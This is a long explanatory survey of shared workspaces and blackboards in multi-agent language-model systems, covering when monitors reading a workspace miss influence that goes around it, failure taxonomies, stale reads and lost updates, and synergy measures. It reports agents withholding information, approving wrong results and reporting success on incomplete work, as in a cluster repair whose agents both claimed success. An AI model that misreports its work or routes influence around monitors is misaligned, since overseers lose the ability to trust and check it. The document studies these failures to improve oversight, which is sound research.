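A blackboard may hold any number of entries, and components usually have to check it to find out what to do next. In *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, Shang (2026) considers this reliance on repeatedly checking a passive store a basic weakness. The criticism applies to many shared folders, but less to Hearsay-II, where a change to the blackboard made the relevant programs eligible to run. LbMAS goes further and puts the entire blackboard into each component's prompt, which is close to broadcasting with no size limit. Competition for a small space therefore distinguishes a global workspace from a blackboard more than broadcasting does.

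Broadcasting makes it easier to tell which components have received an entry. If every component receives the same content at every step, the log shows what each component received, but not whether it used that content.

In the contract agent, broadcasting would have given the checker the searcher's entry as well as the plan. This would probably not have saved the company, because the entry and the plan had the same wrong date and the checker still would not have seen the contract.

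### A workspace inside a neural network

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built a global workspace into neural networks. Their specialists are parts of a single network. In a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each specialist handles one position in the input. Normally every position exchanges information with every other, so the computation required grows with the square of the number of positions. Goyal and colleagues sent the exchange through a few memory slots instead, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of positions.

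Each stage of processing has two steps. In the first, the specialists compete to write to the workspace:

M ← softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

M is the workspace, with one row per slot. The network calculates Q from what the slots already hold, and K and V from the current states of the specialists. QKᵀ scores how well each specialist's information matches each slot, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a reasonable range. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, so each slot takes in a weighted average of the rows of V. In a stricter version, only the few specialists with the highest scores can write to the workspace.

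The second step is the broadcast. Every specialist k updates its state h using all the slots:

hₖ ← hₖ + Σⱼ sₖⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from slot j, and sₖⱼ is the weight that specialist k gives it.

Q depends on the slots' existing contents, so what is already in the workspace influences what gets in next. A bad entry could therefore mislead the specialists and also make the wrong material more likely to get in during the next round.

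The gains varied by task. In a test of tracking a hidden object through a video, the best workspace version scored 71.3% and an ordinary Transformer 70.8%, a difference within the spread between runs. The effect was much larger for predicting how bouncing balls move. For this task, Goyal and colleagues added a workspace to an existing model and varied the number of slots. The separation score below measures how well the model distinguished the balls from one another, where 1 is perfect.

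| Slots | Separation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues see the decline in performance at higher numbers of slots as support for a limited channel. But two slots performed worse than no workspace, so a developer who shrinks a workspace to make it easier to read may also make the system perform worse.

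This workspace would be hard to read in any case, because its slots contain numbers in a code that the specialists learned together. Without the stricter rule, every specialist also contributes a little to every slot, so a slot's contents can't be traced to a single specialist.

### Two designs for language agents

In a language agent, the entries can be ordinary sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, argue that such agents could easily be conscious if global workspace theory is correct, and sketch an architecture to show how. They start from the characters in Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model controls each resident. Each character has a "memory stream", a file of everything it has observed, believed or planned, so nothing has to compete for entry. A retrieval function later selects which entries to show the model.

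Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would split the file into three modules, one for perceptions, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans, and connect them to a central workspace. At intervals, a competition function would choose 50 items to enter the workspace: the 10 most salient perceptions, and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans with the highest combined score for importance, recency and relevance to the situation. If the workspace needs a fixed limit, a refresh function can rank the 50 new items together with the current contents and keep the top 50.

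They argue that limit isn't essential to consciousness, because someone whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would still be conscious. The limit matters for oversight because a person can read 50 sentences at each step but not ten thousand. The drawback is that an item ranked 51st has no influence, even if it is true.

Shang's design, Global Workspace Agents, runs in a repeating cycle:

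1. An attention component looks at the short-term memory and any new input, and retrieves related material from long-term memory.
2. A generator proposes several thoughts, and a critic scores each from −5 to +5.
3. A "meta" component picks the winner. It sees the scores but doesn't have to follow them.
4. The winning thought goes into short-term memory, and the system either answers the user or starts another cycle.

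Shang describes components that all monitor the broadcast and act when it is relevant to them. The published algorithm is more conventional, since it calls the components in the same order every time. Only the generator produces thoughts, so the competition is among one component's ideas rather than among specialists. The candidates and their scores also go directly to the meta component, and short-term memory stores only the winner. Shang reports no experiments, so the paper doesn't show whether the design works better than a blackboard.

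### The case for watching the workspace

*Mind the gap*, a paper on the study of creativity, describes Baars's workspace as something like an AI blackboard with added constraints, and as the only route by which the specialists exchange information. If a system works this way, anything one component contributes to another's work has to pass through the workspace, so a small workspace would be a natural place to inspect. In a system of eight components, one monitor reading the workspace could replace 28 monitors, one for each pair of components.

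Baars's own account gives some reason for caution. His theater has a director, a playwright and scene setters, who stand for unconscious processes that shape what happens on stage without appearing there. The word "set" means one thing after "tennis" and another after "tools", and readers are not aware of choosing between the meanings. An agent's instructions and settings work in a similar way. In Shang's design, the scaffold makes the generator's output more random when recent thoughts become too similar:

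T = T₀ + αe^(−βH)

T is the generator's randomness setting, T₀ is its normal value, H is the variety of recent thoughts, and α and β set the size and sensitivity of the adjustment. The adjustment changes what the generator proposes but would not be visible to someone reading the short-term memory.

The workspace also leaves out losing candidates. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recount that when each eye sees a different picture, people see the two alternately and never both at once. Their conditions for a global workspace include making its contents more coherent. A contract agent built this way might well keep the March date, which fits the plan, and drop the one entry that gives the correct date in May. Someone reading the workspace would not see the disagreement unless the scaffold had saved the rejected entries separately, much as Hearsay-II's queue kept the actions that never ran.

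### AFGW's four modules

Researchers can test whether influence passes through a workspace. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) published a set of tests and a small language model built for the purpose, called AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace). It has 6.9 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial language model.

Each input describes four objects, four people and four places in sentences such as "The holder of football is Jeff" and "Jeff is in the room". AFGW has four modules. The holder module can read only the sentences about who holds what, and the location module can read only the sentences about where people are. The other two have no memory to read and only take part in the competition. If the question is "Where is the football?", the location module has to answer, but only the holder module can look up who has the football.

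AFGW goes through four rounds for each piece of text it generates. In every round, the two reading modules look something up, and all four modules update their internal states and write a packet of numbers each. The packets compete with one another and with an empty option, and a weighted mixture of them is broadcast to every module before its next turn. The output stage, which produces the words, receives the answering module's state and last lookup but does not read the workspace directly. He and Wu trained the model only on final answers, so the modules had to learn what to send without direct supervision.

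### Switching the workspace off

In the first test, He and Wu replaced every broadcast with zeros. They proved that the answer then depends only on the question Q and the answering module's own records B:

answer = F(Q, B)

The proof checks every way other information could arrive. The model encodes each record separately, its output involves no randomness, and only the broadcast connects the modules. With the workspace off, two worlds with the same question and the same location records must therefore get the same answer, even if different people hold the football. The resulting information bound is that the model can't do better than the best possible guesser that sees only Q and B.

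On the test questions that needed both memories, such a guesser would be right 46–53% of the time. The four main models got 98% right with the workspace on but only 21–27% with it off, which is worse than the guesser, so they had come to rely on the workspace more than the design required. On questions that needed only one memory, turning the workspace off lowered their accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points.

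### Swapping a message

The drop in accuracy shows that the workspace matters, but not what information it carries. The holder module might send a name for the location module to look up, which He and Wu call recombination. If the holder module can read both kinds of record, it might instead work out the place and send that, leaving the location module only to pass it on, which they call relay.

To distinguish them, He and Wu substituted a message from a different world. For example, in the first world, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football in the kitchen. The model answers where the football is in the first world, but receives the holder module's packet from the second. If the location module ignores the packet, the answer stays "room". If it relays the second world's answer, the answer is "kitchen". If it combines the new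 name, Bill, with its own records, the answer is "hospital", which is wrong in both worlds. The main models gave the combined answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% when He and Wu left the packets unchanged.

The foreign packet changed the answer by changing which record the location module looked up. When they kept the foreign packet but restored the module's original memory queries, the original answer came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original broadcast and inserted only the altered queries, they got the changed answer just as reliably.

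This is a problem for a monitor that looks for the answer in the messages. The packet pointed to Bill, but "hospital" came from the receiver's own records, so predicting the packet's effect would have required knowing what those records contained.

Another version had one sender and three receivers, which knew people's locations, colors and access rights. When a single packet was swapped, all three receivers gave the answers that followed from combining it with their own knowledge in 84% of episodes, compared with 3% without the swap. Baars's point about local interpretation holds here, and one bad broadcast can evidently mislead several components in different ways at once.

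### Models that go around the broadcast

He and Wu then trained two models with a looser design. These also had four modules, four rounds, competition and a broadcast, but one module could read all the records, and the output stage could read the workspace directly. The task used short stories about people who move around and pick things up. Both models answered every test question correctly, including those that required finding who had an object and then where that person went.

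Zeroing the broadcast to the modules changed none of 2,048 answers. Replacing it in all four rounds with the broadcast from another question also changed none. The one reading module did all the steps by itself, so a monitor on the broadcast would have tracked a channel that had almost no effect on the answers.

AFGW closes both openings by splitting the records between two modules and keeping the output stage away from the workspace. But an opening doesn't always lead to a bypass. In eight other models, one module could read both kinds of record, and all eight still recombined in about 97% of cases.

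Training also affects what the workspace carries. In two models with the same architecture, the sender could read both memories. When training one model, He and Wu scrambled the receiver's relevant records, so only the sender could work out the answer. That model learned to relay, while the other learned to recombine. Four more models learned to mostly relay when the records were scrambled in only a quarter of the relevant training examples.

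The table compares the main cases. For the relay model and its twin, He and Wu swapped three packets instead of one.

| Model | Correct, workspace on | Correct, workspace off | After a swapped message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main AFGW models | 98% | 24% | 97% combined answers |
| Relay model | 99.8% | 9% | 99.8% the other world's answer |
| Its twin | 100% | 24% | 100% combined answers |
| One module reads everything | 100% | 100% | No change |
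| Second route between the readers | 71% | 68% | 21% switched to combined answers |

The last row shows that switching a channel off can be a misleading test of whether a model uses it. He and Wu added a direct link between the two reading modules and trained these models with the workspace off half the time. With the workspace zeroed, the two models got only 22 and 6 fewer answers right out of 512, so they could manage without it. But they were still using it, since swapping a packet changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined answer, while random noise of the same size changed only 3 and 2.

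### Shared files, tools and base models

Agents built from language models rarely close the other routes between components. DeLM's components, for instance, copy shared files in addition to reading its log. If the contract agent's searcher changes a date in the supplier database and the planner later looks it up there, the influence passes through the database and leaves no entry in the workspace. The same can happen with a web page or an inbox. Developers who want to rely on inspecting the workspace need to list every other place that one component can change and another can read, and restrict or monitor those places.

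A common base model causes a different problem. Nothing passes through it during a run, so it doesn't invalidate He and Wu's bound. But F can draw on everything the model learned in training. AFGW could not have learned in training who held the football in a newly invented world, whereas a commercial language model may already have learned the answer to a question about a famous company. Such a model might do almost as well with the workspace off as with it on, and we would then learn little from the bound.

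Two components that run on the same model can also make the same mistake without influencing each other. Someone reading the workspace might wrongly conclude that the second copied the first, or that their agreement is independent confirmation.

The swap test is still useful in these conditions, as long as the model could not have learned the facts in training. He and Wu tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained language model. The model first named the owner of an object, then looked up that person's locker code in a table. Swapping the model's internal representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The effect was weaker than in AFGW. Disabling the representation of the name only reduced correct answers from 100 to 69, so the model also had other routes to the answer.

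The contract agent could have a similar test. Suppose the searcher is meant to post which contract is in force, and the planner is meant to look up the end date in its own table. In the first run, contract A is in force, and the planner's table lists May as the end date for A and August for B. In the second run, contract B is in force and ends in October. The developer then repeats the first run with the searcher's entry from the second. If the plan now uses August, the planner used the entry to look up the date in its own table. If it uses October, the planner copied the date from the entry. If it still uses May, the planner ignored the entry, and the developer should check whether the planner had already learned from a shared file that contract A was in force.

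## How do teams of language models fail when they work through shared records?

Teams of language models fail in many of the same ways as single models. They misread the task, repeat steps they have already finished and stop too early. A shared record adds a few other failures, such as one component acting on the old version of a fact that another has just corrected. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to classify and count multi-agent failures, which it lists in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

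### The fourteen failure modes in MAST

Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are ready-made systems for running several models as a team. One framework, ChatDev, imitates a software company by giving its components roles such as programmer and tester.

To build the taxonomy, expert annotators read 150 of the traces without a fixed list of failures, noted what went wrong and grouped their notes into types. Several annotators then labeled the same traces independently, discussed their differences and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a high kappa of 0.88. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

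A language model applied the finished definitions to the full collection. Its agreement with human labels was lower (a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.88), so the shares in the table are less reliable than they would be at 0.88. Each share is a fraction of all labeled failures, and one run can contain several failures.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | A component breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
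| | Disobeying the role specification | A component does another role's job | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | A component redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out and the work slips back | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | A component doesn't recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between components (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no reason | 2.2% |
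| | Failure to ask for clarification | A component guesses at something unclear | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | A component doesn't pass on something important | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another component's input | A component disregards what another told it | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | A component does something other than what it reasoned it should do | 13.2% |
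| Verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check approves a wrong result | 9.1% |

Many of these faults could occur in a single model working alone. Only two modes, withholding information and ignoring another component's input, directly involve one component failing to use a fact that another has. Together they make up 2.7% of the failures, which is probably an underestimate, because annotators can easily overlook an omitted fact unless they already know it existed.

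*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents that keep their data private from one another, points out that the systems in MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace, and argues that three of MAST's failure modes (step repetition, loss of history and conversation reset) presuppose a shared process. These three modes account for 20.7% of MAST's failures. A model working alone can also repeat a step or lose track of what it has done, so this figure doesn't show that the shared workspace caused those failures.

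### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems by rewriting the components' instructions and, separately, by changing how the components work together. In AG2, which they tested on school-level math problems, the new structure had separate components for solving, coding and verifying. In ChatDev, the new structure allowed the work to go back for further changes until the component acting as chief technology officer approved it.

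| System and test | Original | Clearer instructions | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, math | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, math | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |
| ChatDev, whole programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, single functions | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The repairs helped, but even the best version of ChatDev failed on more than half of the whole programs. Cemri and colleagues conclude that reliable teams need deeper changes to their structure. The results for ChatDev fit that view better than those for AG2, where clearer instructions did at least as well as the new structure.

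The traces came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and older models, which are several generations behind current ones. The failure modes are still useful for describing what goes wrong, but there is little reason to expect each one to account for the same share of failures today.

### MAST's labels on newer models

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the labels to traces of agents that use newer models to carry out investigations. Of all the failure modes, incorrect verification showed the largest gap between failed and successful runs. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. A monitor that looked for incorrect verification would catch most failures, but with GPT-OSS-120B it would also flag half of the successful runs.

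Failure labels depend on who assigns them. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models have different characteristic failures, and that the language models judging those failures can disagree about the label even with the same inputs and definitions. A team that wants to know how its own system fails should probably label some of its traces by hand.

MAST also covers only some of the failures that occur in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures from the research literature and the code-hosting site GitHub into 65 types. By its count, 63% of the GitHub failures fell into types with no counterpart in MAST. A closer look at 50 of them gave a figure of 78%, though the two methods gave different results for 14 of the 50. MAST made finer distinctions among coordination problems between components.

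### Conflicting figures that nobody puts together

To measure how often facts go missing, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted conflicting numbers in 11 tasks in which an agent reviews a company's documents and writes a report on possible problems. They picked numbers that recurred in the documents, such as a year's revenue, and changed them in some folders but not others, creating 73 conflicts. The agent received only the ordinary review instructions, so nothing pointed it to the planted numbers.

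The study compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could read documents itself and also hand work to other components, called workers. In the third, the lead had to delegate. Each worker read its own part of the documents, and the lead could read only what the workers sent. Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task twice under each arrangement, with about the same spending. This gave each arrangement 438 chances to catch a conflict.

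| | Single agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| The lead had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The report contained both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, the team read more but noticed less. Most of the loss happened when workers reported to the lead. The workers together had read both figures in 301 cases, but their reports contained both in only 106. A worker who sees one revenue figure has no reason to think it matters, because it looks odd only next to the figure in another worker's folder. Reports left out at least one of the two figures 73.2% of the time when different workers had read them, compared with 50.5% when a single worker had read both.

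The final reports show the same pattern. When one worker had read both figures, the team flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, and the single agent flagged 22.5% of the same ones. When the figures were split between workers, the team flagged 10.0% and the single agent 18.9%.

The overall drop in detection, from 16.2% to 13.2%, is weak evidence by itself. It reflects a fall from 71 detected conflicts to 58, across only 11 sets of documents. Detection fell by 5.5 percentage points with both GPT models but rose by 2 with Haiku. The loss of figures between the workers and the lead is much larger and occurred with all three models.

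Even with perfect reports, the team would have missed many conflicts. The single agent had both figures in 220 cases and flagged about a third of them. In the compulsory arrangement, the lead had both figures in 107 cases and flagged 58. It flagged 72.2% of conflicts when one worker supplied both figures, but 17.1% when the figures came from different workers. A worker who reports both figures has probably often noticed the conflict already, so the lead only needs to repeat it.

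Optional delegation had the best result, and Zhang and colleagues recommend letting components read overlapping material. That may be good advice, but the GPT models' results did not improve because workers passed on pairs of figures. These models delegated in fewer than half of their runs when delegation was optional, and their workers reported both figures in only 1 of 146 cases for each model.

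This study is only indirect evidence about shared workspaces because it did not test a common record of everything the workers had found. Its workers had separate contexts and sent reports to a lead, though they could also contribute to a shared draft. A common record would have helped only if workers had posted figures that looked ordinary to them and some component had then compared the entries. The 17.1% suggests that having both figures in one place is often not enough.

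Delegation can work better when one worker can recognize the problem alone. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that had to use subagents with agents that were not allowed to. Averaged over five review scenarios, every model covered more of the material with subagents and reported more of the items the researchers had planted. A conflict between two documents is harder to catch because neither document shows the problem by itself.

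### Two writers and one file

Suppose two components of the contract agent share a file that lists the wrong end date for the contract and an outdated email address for the supplier. Each component reads the whole file, corrects one error and saves the whole file again.

| Time | Component A | Component B | The file afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the file | Reads the file | March, old address |
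| 10:02 | Changes March to May and saves | Is still working | May, old address |
| 10:03 | Has finished | Changes the address and saves | March, new address |

Both components made good corrections, but the date is wrong again because component B's save silently overwrote A's change. This is called a lost update. Between 10:02 and 10:03, B was also using a value that had changed since B read it, which is called a stale read.

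A stale read can do damage without a lost update. If B had emailed a cancellation notice at 10:03 instead of saving the file, the notice would have used the March date even though the file had the correct date in May. Someone who opened the file afterwards would find nothing wrong with it. In the original contract case, the entry was false from the start and remained so.

Database engineers have known about both problems for decades. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that language models make them worse because a model may think for seconds or minutes between reading a record and acting on it, while the action takes milliseconds. Other components can change the record several times while the model is thinking. Like the planner in the original contract case, the model will keep using the old value unless something makes it reread the record.

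An append-only log like DeLM's prevents lost updates but not stale reads, since a component can still act before it reads a newer entry. Version checks can catch some lost updates and some stale reads.

### A repair that missed one copy

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stale read on a live cluster, a group of machines that run a company's online services. Someone had installed faulty versions of several services. Agent A had to find and repair all of them. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one service, geo, using whatever version geo was running. The copy would start receiving users at the next release.

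Agent A began by listing the services that needed repair, before the copy existed. At 4.5 seconds, agent B read geo's version, which was still faulty, and at 6.1 seconds it created the copy. At 8.2 seconds, agent A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the copy was still running the faulty version.

If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the right version. The agents never wrote to the same object, so a rule that gave each agent its own objects to change would not have helped. Agent A saw the new copy in its final check but decided it was outside the assigned task. Both agents would have given confident and reasonable answers to a monitor that only asked whether they had done their jobs.

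### How common are stale reads?

Most of the available measurements come from tests that researchers designed to produce conflicts. For CoAgent, the researchers built ten pairs of tasks, including the one with the trial copy, and ran each pair ten times. They counted a run as correct if the result matched what the agents would have produced working one after the other, in either order. When the agents ran at the same time without coordination, 13% of runs were correct.

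In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) measured stale reads in 300 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each of three kinds of work. Stale reads occurred in 1% of sessions in which a planner wrote a plan and an executor then carried it out, 35% of those in which three components handled a support ticket with overlapping reads, and all of those in which an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either changed it. Khan warns that the design of the tasks largely determined these rates, so they aren't estimates for ordinary use. They do show that the order of work strongly affects how often stale reads occur, even with the same model.

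The sources disagree about whether MAST's results already include failures caused by stale reads and inconsistent records. Yang and colleagues blame these faults for an entire MAST category, misalignment between components, which accounted for 36.9% of failures in an older version of the study. In the current version, the category accounts for 32.3%, and 27.4 of those percentage points come from three failure modes: a mismatch between reasoning and action, derailment, and failure to ask for clarification. Stale reads could cause some of these failures, but the modes' definitions don't imply that they do. Khan thinks such taxonomies largely miss these faults because the benchmarks behind them rarely make components compete for the same record, and that seems closer to the truth.

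Some indirect evidence also comes from CAID, a coding system that gives each component its own copy of the code and checks the changes when it merges them. In results cited by Yang and colleagues, CAID scored 63.3% with separate copies and 55.5% without them, while a single agent scored 57.2%. The team therefore appears to have lost its advantage over a single agent when its components shared one copy. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from stale reads, lost updates or half-finished changes that other components encountered.

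### Two agents with different orders

Teams can also fail when every entry is true and up to date, because the components have different goals for the same file. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 155 pairs of programming tasks. In each pair, two developers each give their own agent a separate request for the same codebase.

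In 70 pairs, the requests are complementary. One agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In the other 85, the requests conflict. One developer might want names sorted ignoring capitalization, while the other wants an option for descending order. Both requests can be met, but only with a line of code that does both.

A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied both in 86% of the complementary pairs and 62% of the colliding pairs. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, did so in 57% and 16%. Each agent's solution usually worked on its own, but the combined code often satisfied only one developer. When the agents took turns, they succeeded about half the time.

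Telling each agent that another existed made little difference. Giving them a shared file for updates, or a way to send messages, recovered only a small part of the loss and cost more. The agents usually wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and did not follow it. A monitor reading the shared file could see a sensible agreement and wrongly conclude that the agents had solved the problem.

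The researchers kept only colliding pairs whose two reference solutions failed when simply combined, so the 16% is weak evidence about ordinary programming. The comparison with the single agent is more useful because that agent was given the same tasks.

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's Codex rebuild whole programs, either alone or with subagents that worked on the same files in a shared folder. On randomly chosen tasks, Codex with subagents passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than Codex alone, at up to 3.8 times the cost.

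On some hard tasks the gain was much larger. When rebuilding a database tool called atlas, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests and a team passed 77%. But a single agent that was also told to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code passed 75%. Much of the team's advantage on this task seems to have come from more checking, which doesn't require a team. In very long runs, one component of a team sometimes edited code that others relied on and broke tests that had been passing.

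### Faults in deployed software

There are few documented cases from deployed systems with enough detail to show how the failure happened. Khan says that finding traces of stale reads in production is still a research problem.

The clearest case is a fault in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance. An open issue in the project described a lost update, in which one write replaced another and the software gave no error. Khan reproduced the fault using the project's own regression test, although this does not show that it harmed anyone. Khan also found that LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, could complete a model's tool calls out of order. That could matter if one call creates a record and the next one changes it.

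GitHub provides better data on how often agents interfere with one another's work. Developers and agents propose changes there as pull requests, and the underlying software, Git, reports a conflict when two sets of changes alter the same text in incompatible ways. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found such conflicts in nearly 20% of pairs of parallel pull requests from the same agent platform, and about twice as often in pairs from different platforms. Most of the affected files contained source code. Agents often disagreed about whether a file should exist, or separately created different versions of the same new file.

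These agents did not necessarily belong to one team, and a reported conflict may not lead to an incident, since someone can resolve it before the changes go in. But the figures come from real projects rather than tasks designed to produce conflicts, so they better reflect how often agents' work conflicts in practice.

### Which failures does the record cause?

The shared record causes some, but not all, of the failures that occur around it. It causes lost updates in a fairly strict sense, because two components can't overwrite each other's changes unless they write to the same place.

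Giving every component a private copy does not prevent stale reads, however, because each copy goes out of date as soon as another component makes a change and stays out of date until the copies are merged. In the cluster example, agent B would still have copied the faulty version if it had been reading from a private copy. With a shared record, a component can at least get the newer value if it reads the record again.

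A record can also be out of date for everyone. Many coding projects have an instruction file that every agent reads at the start, and developers sometimes change the code without updating the file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in 320 runs on such projects. As the title indicates, the agents could follow the outdated file even though the code showed that the project had changed. Rereading the file wouldn't help, and every component that reads it can make the same mistake. The damage can grow if components write their mistakes back into the record.

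Other failures happen because the shared record is missing or incomplete. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) simulates workers who choose from a common pool of tasks. If a worker can reserve a task while working on it, two workers won't do it at the same time. But without a record of finished tasks, another worker may pick it up later and do it again. The simulation uses simple programs rather than language models, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often this happens in real teams. A record of finished tasks might prevent some step repetition, MAST's most common failure, if components check it before they start.

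The record can also expose a failure that would otherwise stay hidden. The conflicts on GitHub were discovered because the agents put their changes in one place and Git could not merge them automatically. If the incompatible changes had stayed on separate computers, there would have been no warning.

Software that merges edits more smoothly can remove the warning that two edits conflict. *AgentRoom* (2026) lets several coding agents type into the same file at once and merges their edits so that none are lost. If two agents insert incompatible versions of a function at the same place, the file keeps both and the software reports no conflict. The program then fails when someone tries to compile or run it. Incompatible end dates in a shared contract would not cause such a failure, because a contract is not compiled or run.

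## When does a group of components do what none of them does alone?

A component that has read only one of two revenue figures cannot detect whether they conflict. Some of an agent's behavior likewise depends on a combination of entries in the workspace and cannot be predicted from any one of them. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, offers a way to measure this dependence.

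### Two random bits

Suppose components A and B each write a random bit, 0 or 1, to a shared workspace. The scaffold sends an email if the bits differ and does nothing if they match.

| A's bit | B's bit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No email |
| 0 | 1 | Email |
| 1 | 0 | Email |
| 1 | 1 | No email |

A monitor that reads only A's bit can't predict better than chance whether the email will go out, because it goes out half the time whether the bit is 0 or 1. B's bit alone is equally uninformative, but the two bits together determine whether the email goes out.

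Mutual information puts numbers on this. It is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y at the start, and H(Y | X) is what remains once X is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. We start with one bit of uncertainty about the email. Knowing A's entry alone removes none of it, so I(A; Y) = 0, and likewise I(B; Y) = 0. Knowing both entries removes all of it, so I(A, B; Y) = 1.

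The monitor has to compare the two writers' entries, not just read them and judge each one separately. A 0 from A is equally common whether or not an email follows, so no score for individual entries could distinguish the two cases.

The example is extreme because the bits are perfectly random. If A wrote 1 nine times out of ten, a monitor that read only B could predict the email with 90% accuracy, which gives it 0.53 bits of information about the email. Entries in real workspaces usually have some pattern, so watching one writer usually reveals something.

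### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a strict use of the word "emergent". A system's behavior qualifies only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task, meaning information that is available only from the parts taken together. Information can also be unique to one part, or redundant, which means that several parts each provide it. With two sources, the amounts add up:

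I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

In the two-bit example, the entire bit is synergistic. In the contract case, the searcher's entry, the plan and the approval all contain the same March date, so any one of them predicts when the email will go out. That information is redundant, so by this criterion the early notice was not emergent.

Synergy is harder to measure than to define because the equation has four unknown parts but only three measurable quantities, I(A; Y), I(B; Y) and I(A, B; Y). Researchers therefore need an extra rule, and a common one sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y). Suppose a payment goes out only if two components both approve it, and each approves at random half the time. The two approvals together give 0.81 bits of information about the payment, and each alone gives 0.31. Under the common rule, 0.31 bits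 are redundant and 0.5 are synergistic. Riedl and Rosas work through the same case with a different method, which measures how much someone could reveal about the payment without revealing anything about either approval, and get 0.31 bits of synergy. Because the result depends on the method, a figure for synergy means little unless the researchers also name their method.

The number of terms grows so fast with the number of components that the full calculation is impractical for six or more, so researchers often measure pairs and take an average or a median. Measuring only pairs can miss a lot, because if the email depended on whether three random bits added up to an odd number, neither a single bit nor any pair would give any information about it.

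The answer also depends on what counts as a component. If a developer treats A and B as one component with a two-bit output, the synergy between them disappears. For oversight, it makes sense to count whatever a single monitor would watch as one component.

### Ten models and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten language models playing a guessing game. Each model guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the models see only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see each other's guesses or how many others are playing. The feedback works as a small shared record, since every guess affects it and every model reads it.

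Models that all think alike do badly in this game. Suppose ten models' guesses must add up to 205. If they all guess 20, the total is 200, which is too low, and if they all guess 21, it is 210, which is too high. Identical players will switch between the two forever, though each is following a sensible strategy. To win, some have to guess 20 while others guess 21.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 instances in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the models received only the rules and advice to keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each model also got an invented identity, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third condition kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what the others might guess.

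One test asked whether the group's error predicted its own next value better than the individual guesses did:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ; Vₜ₊₁)

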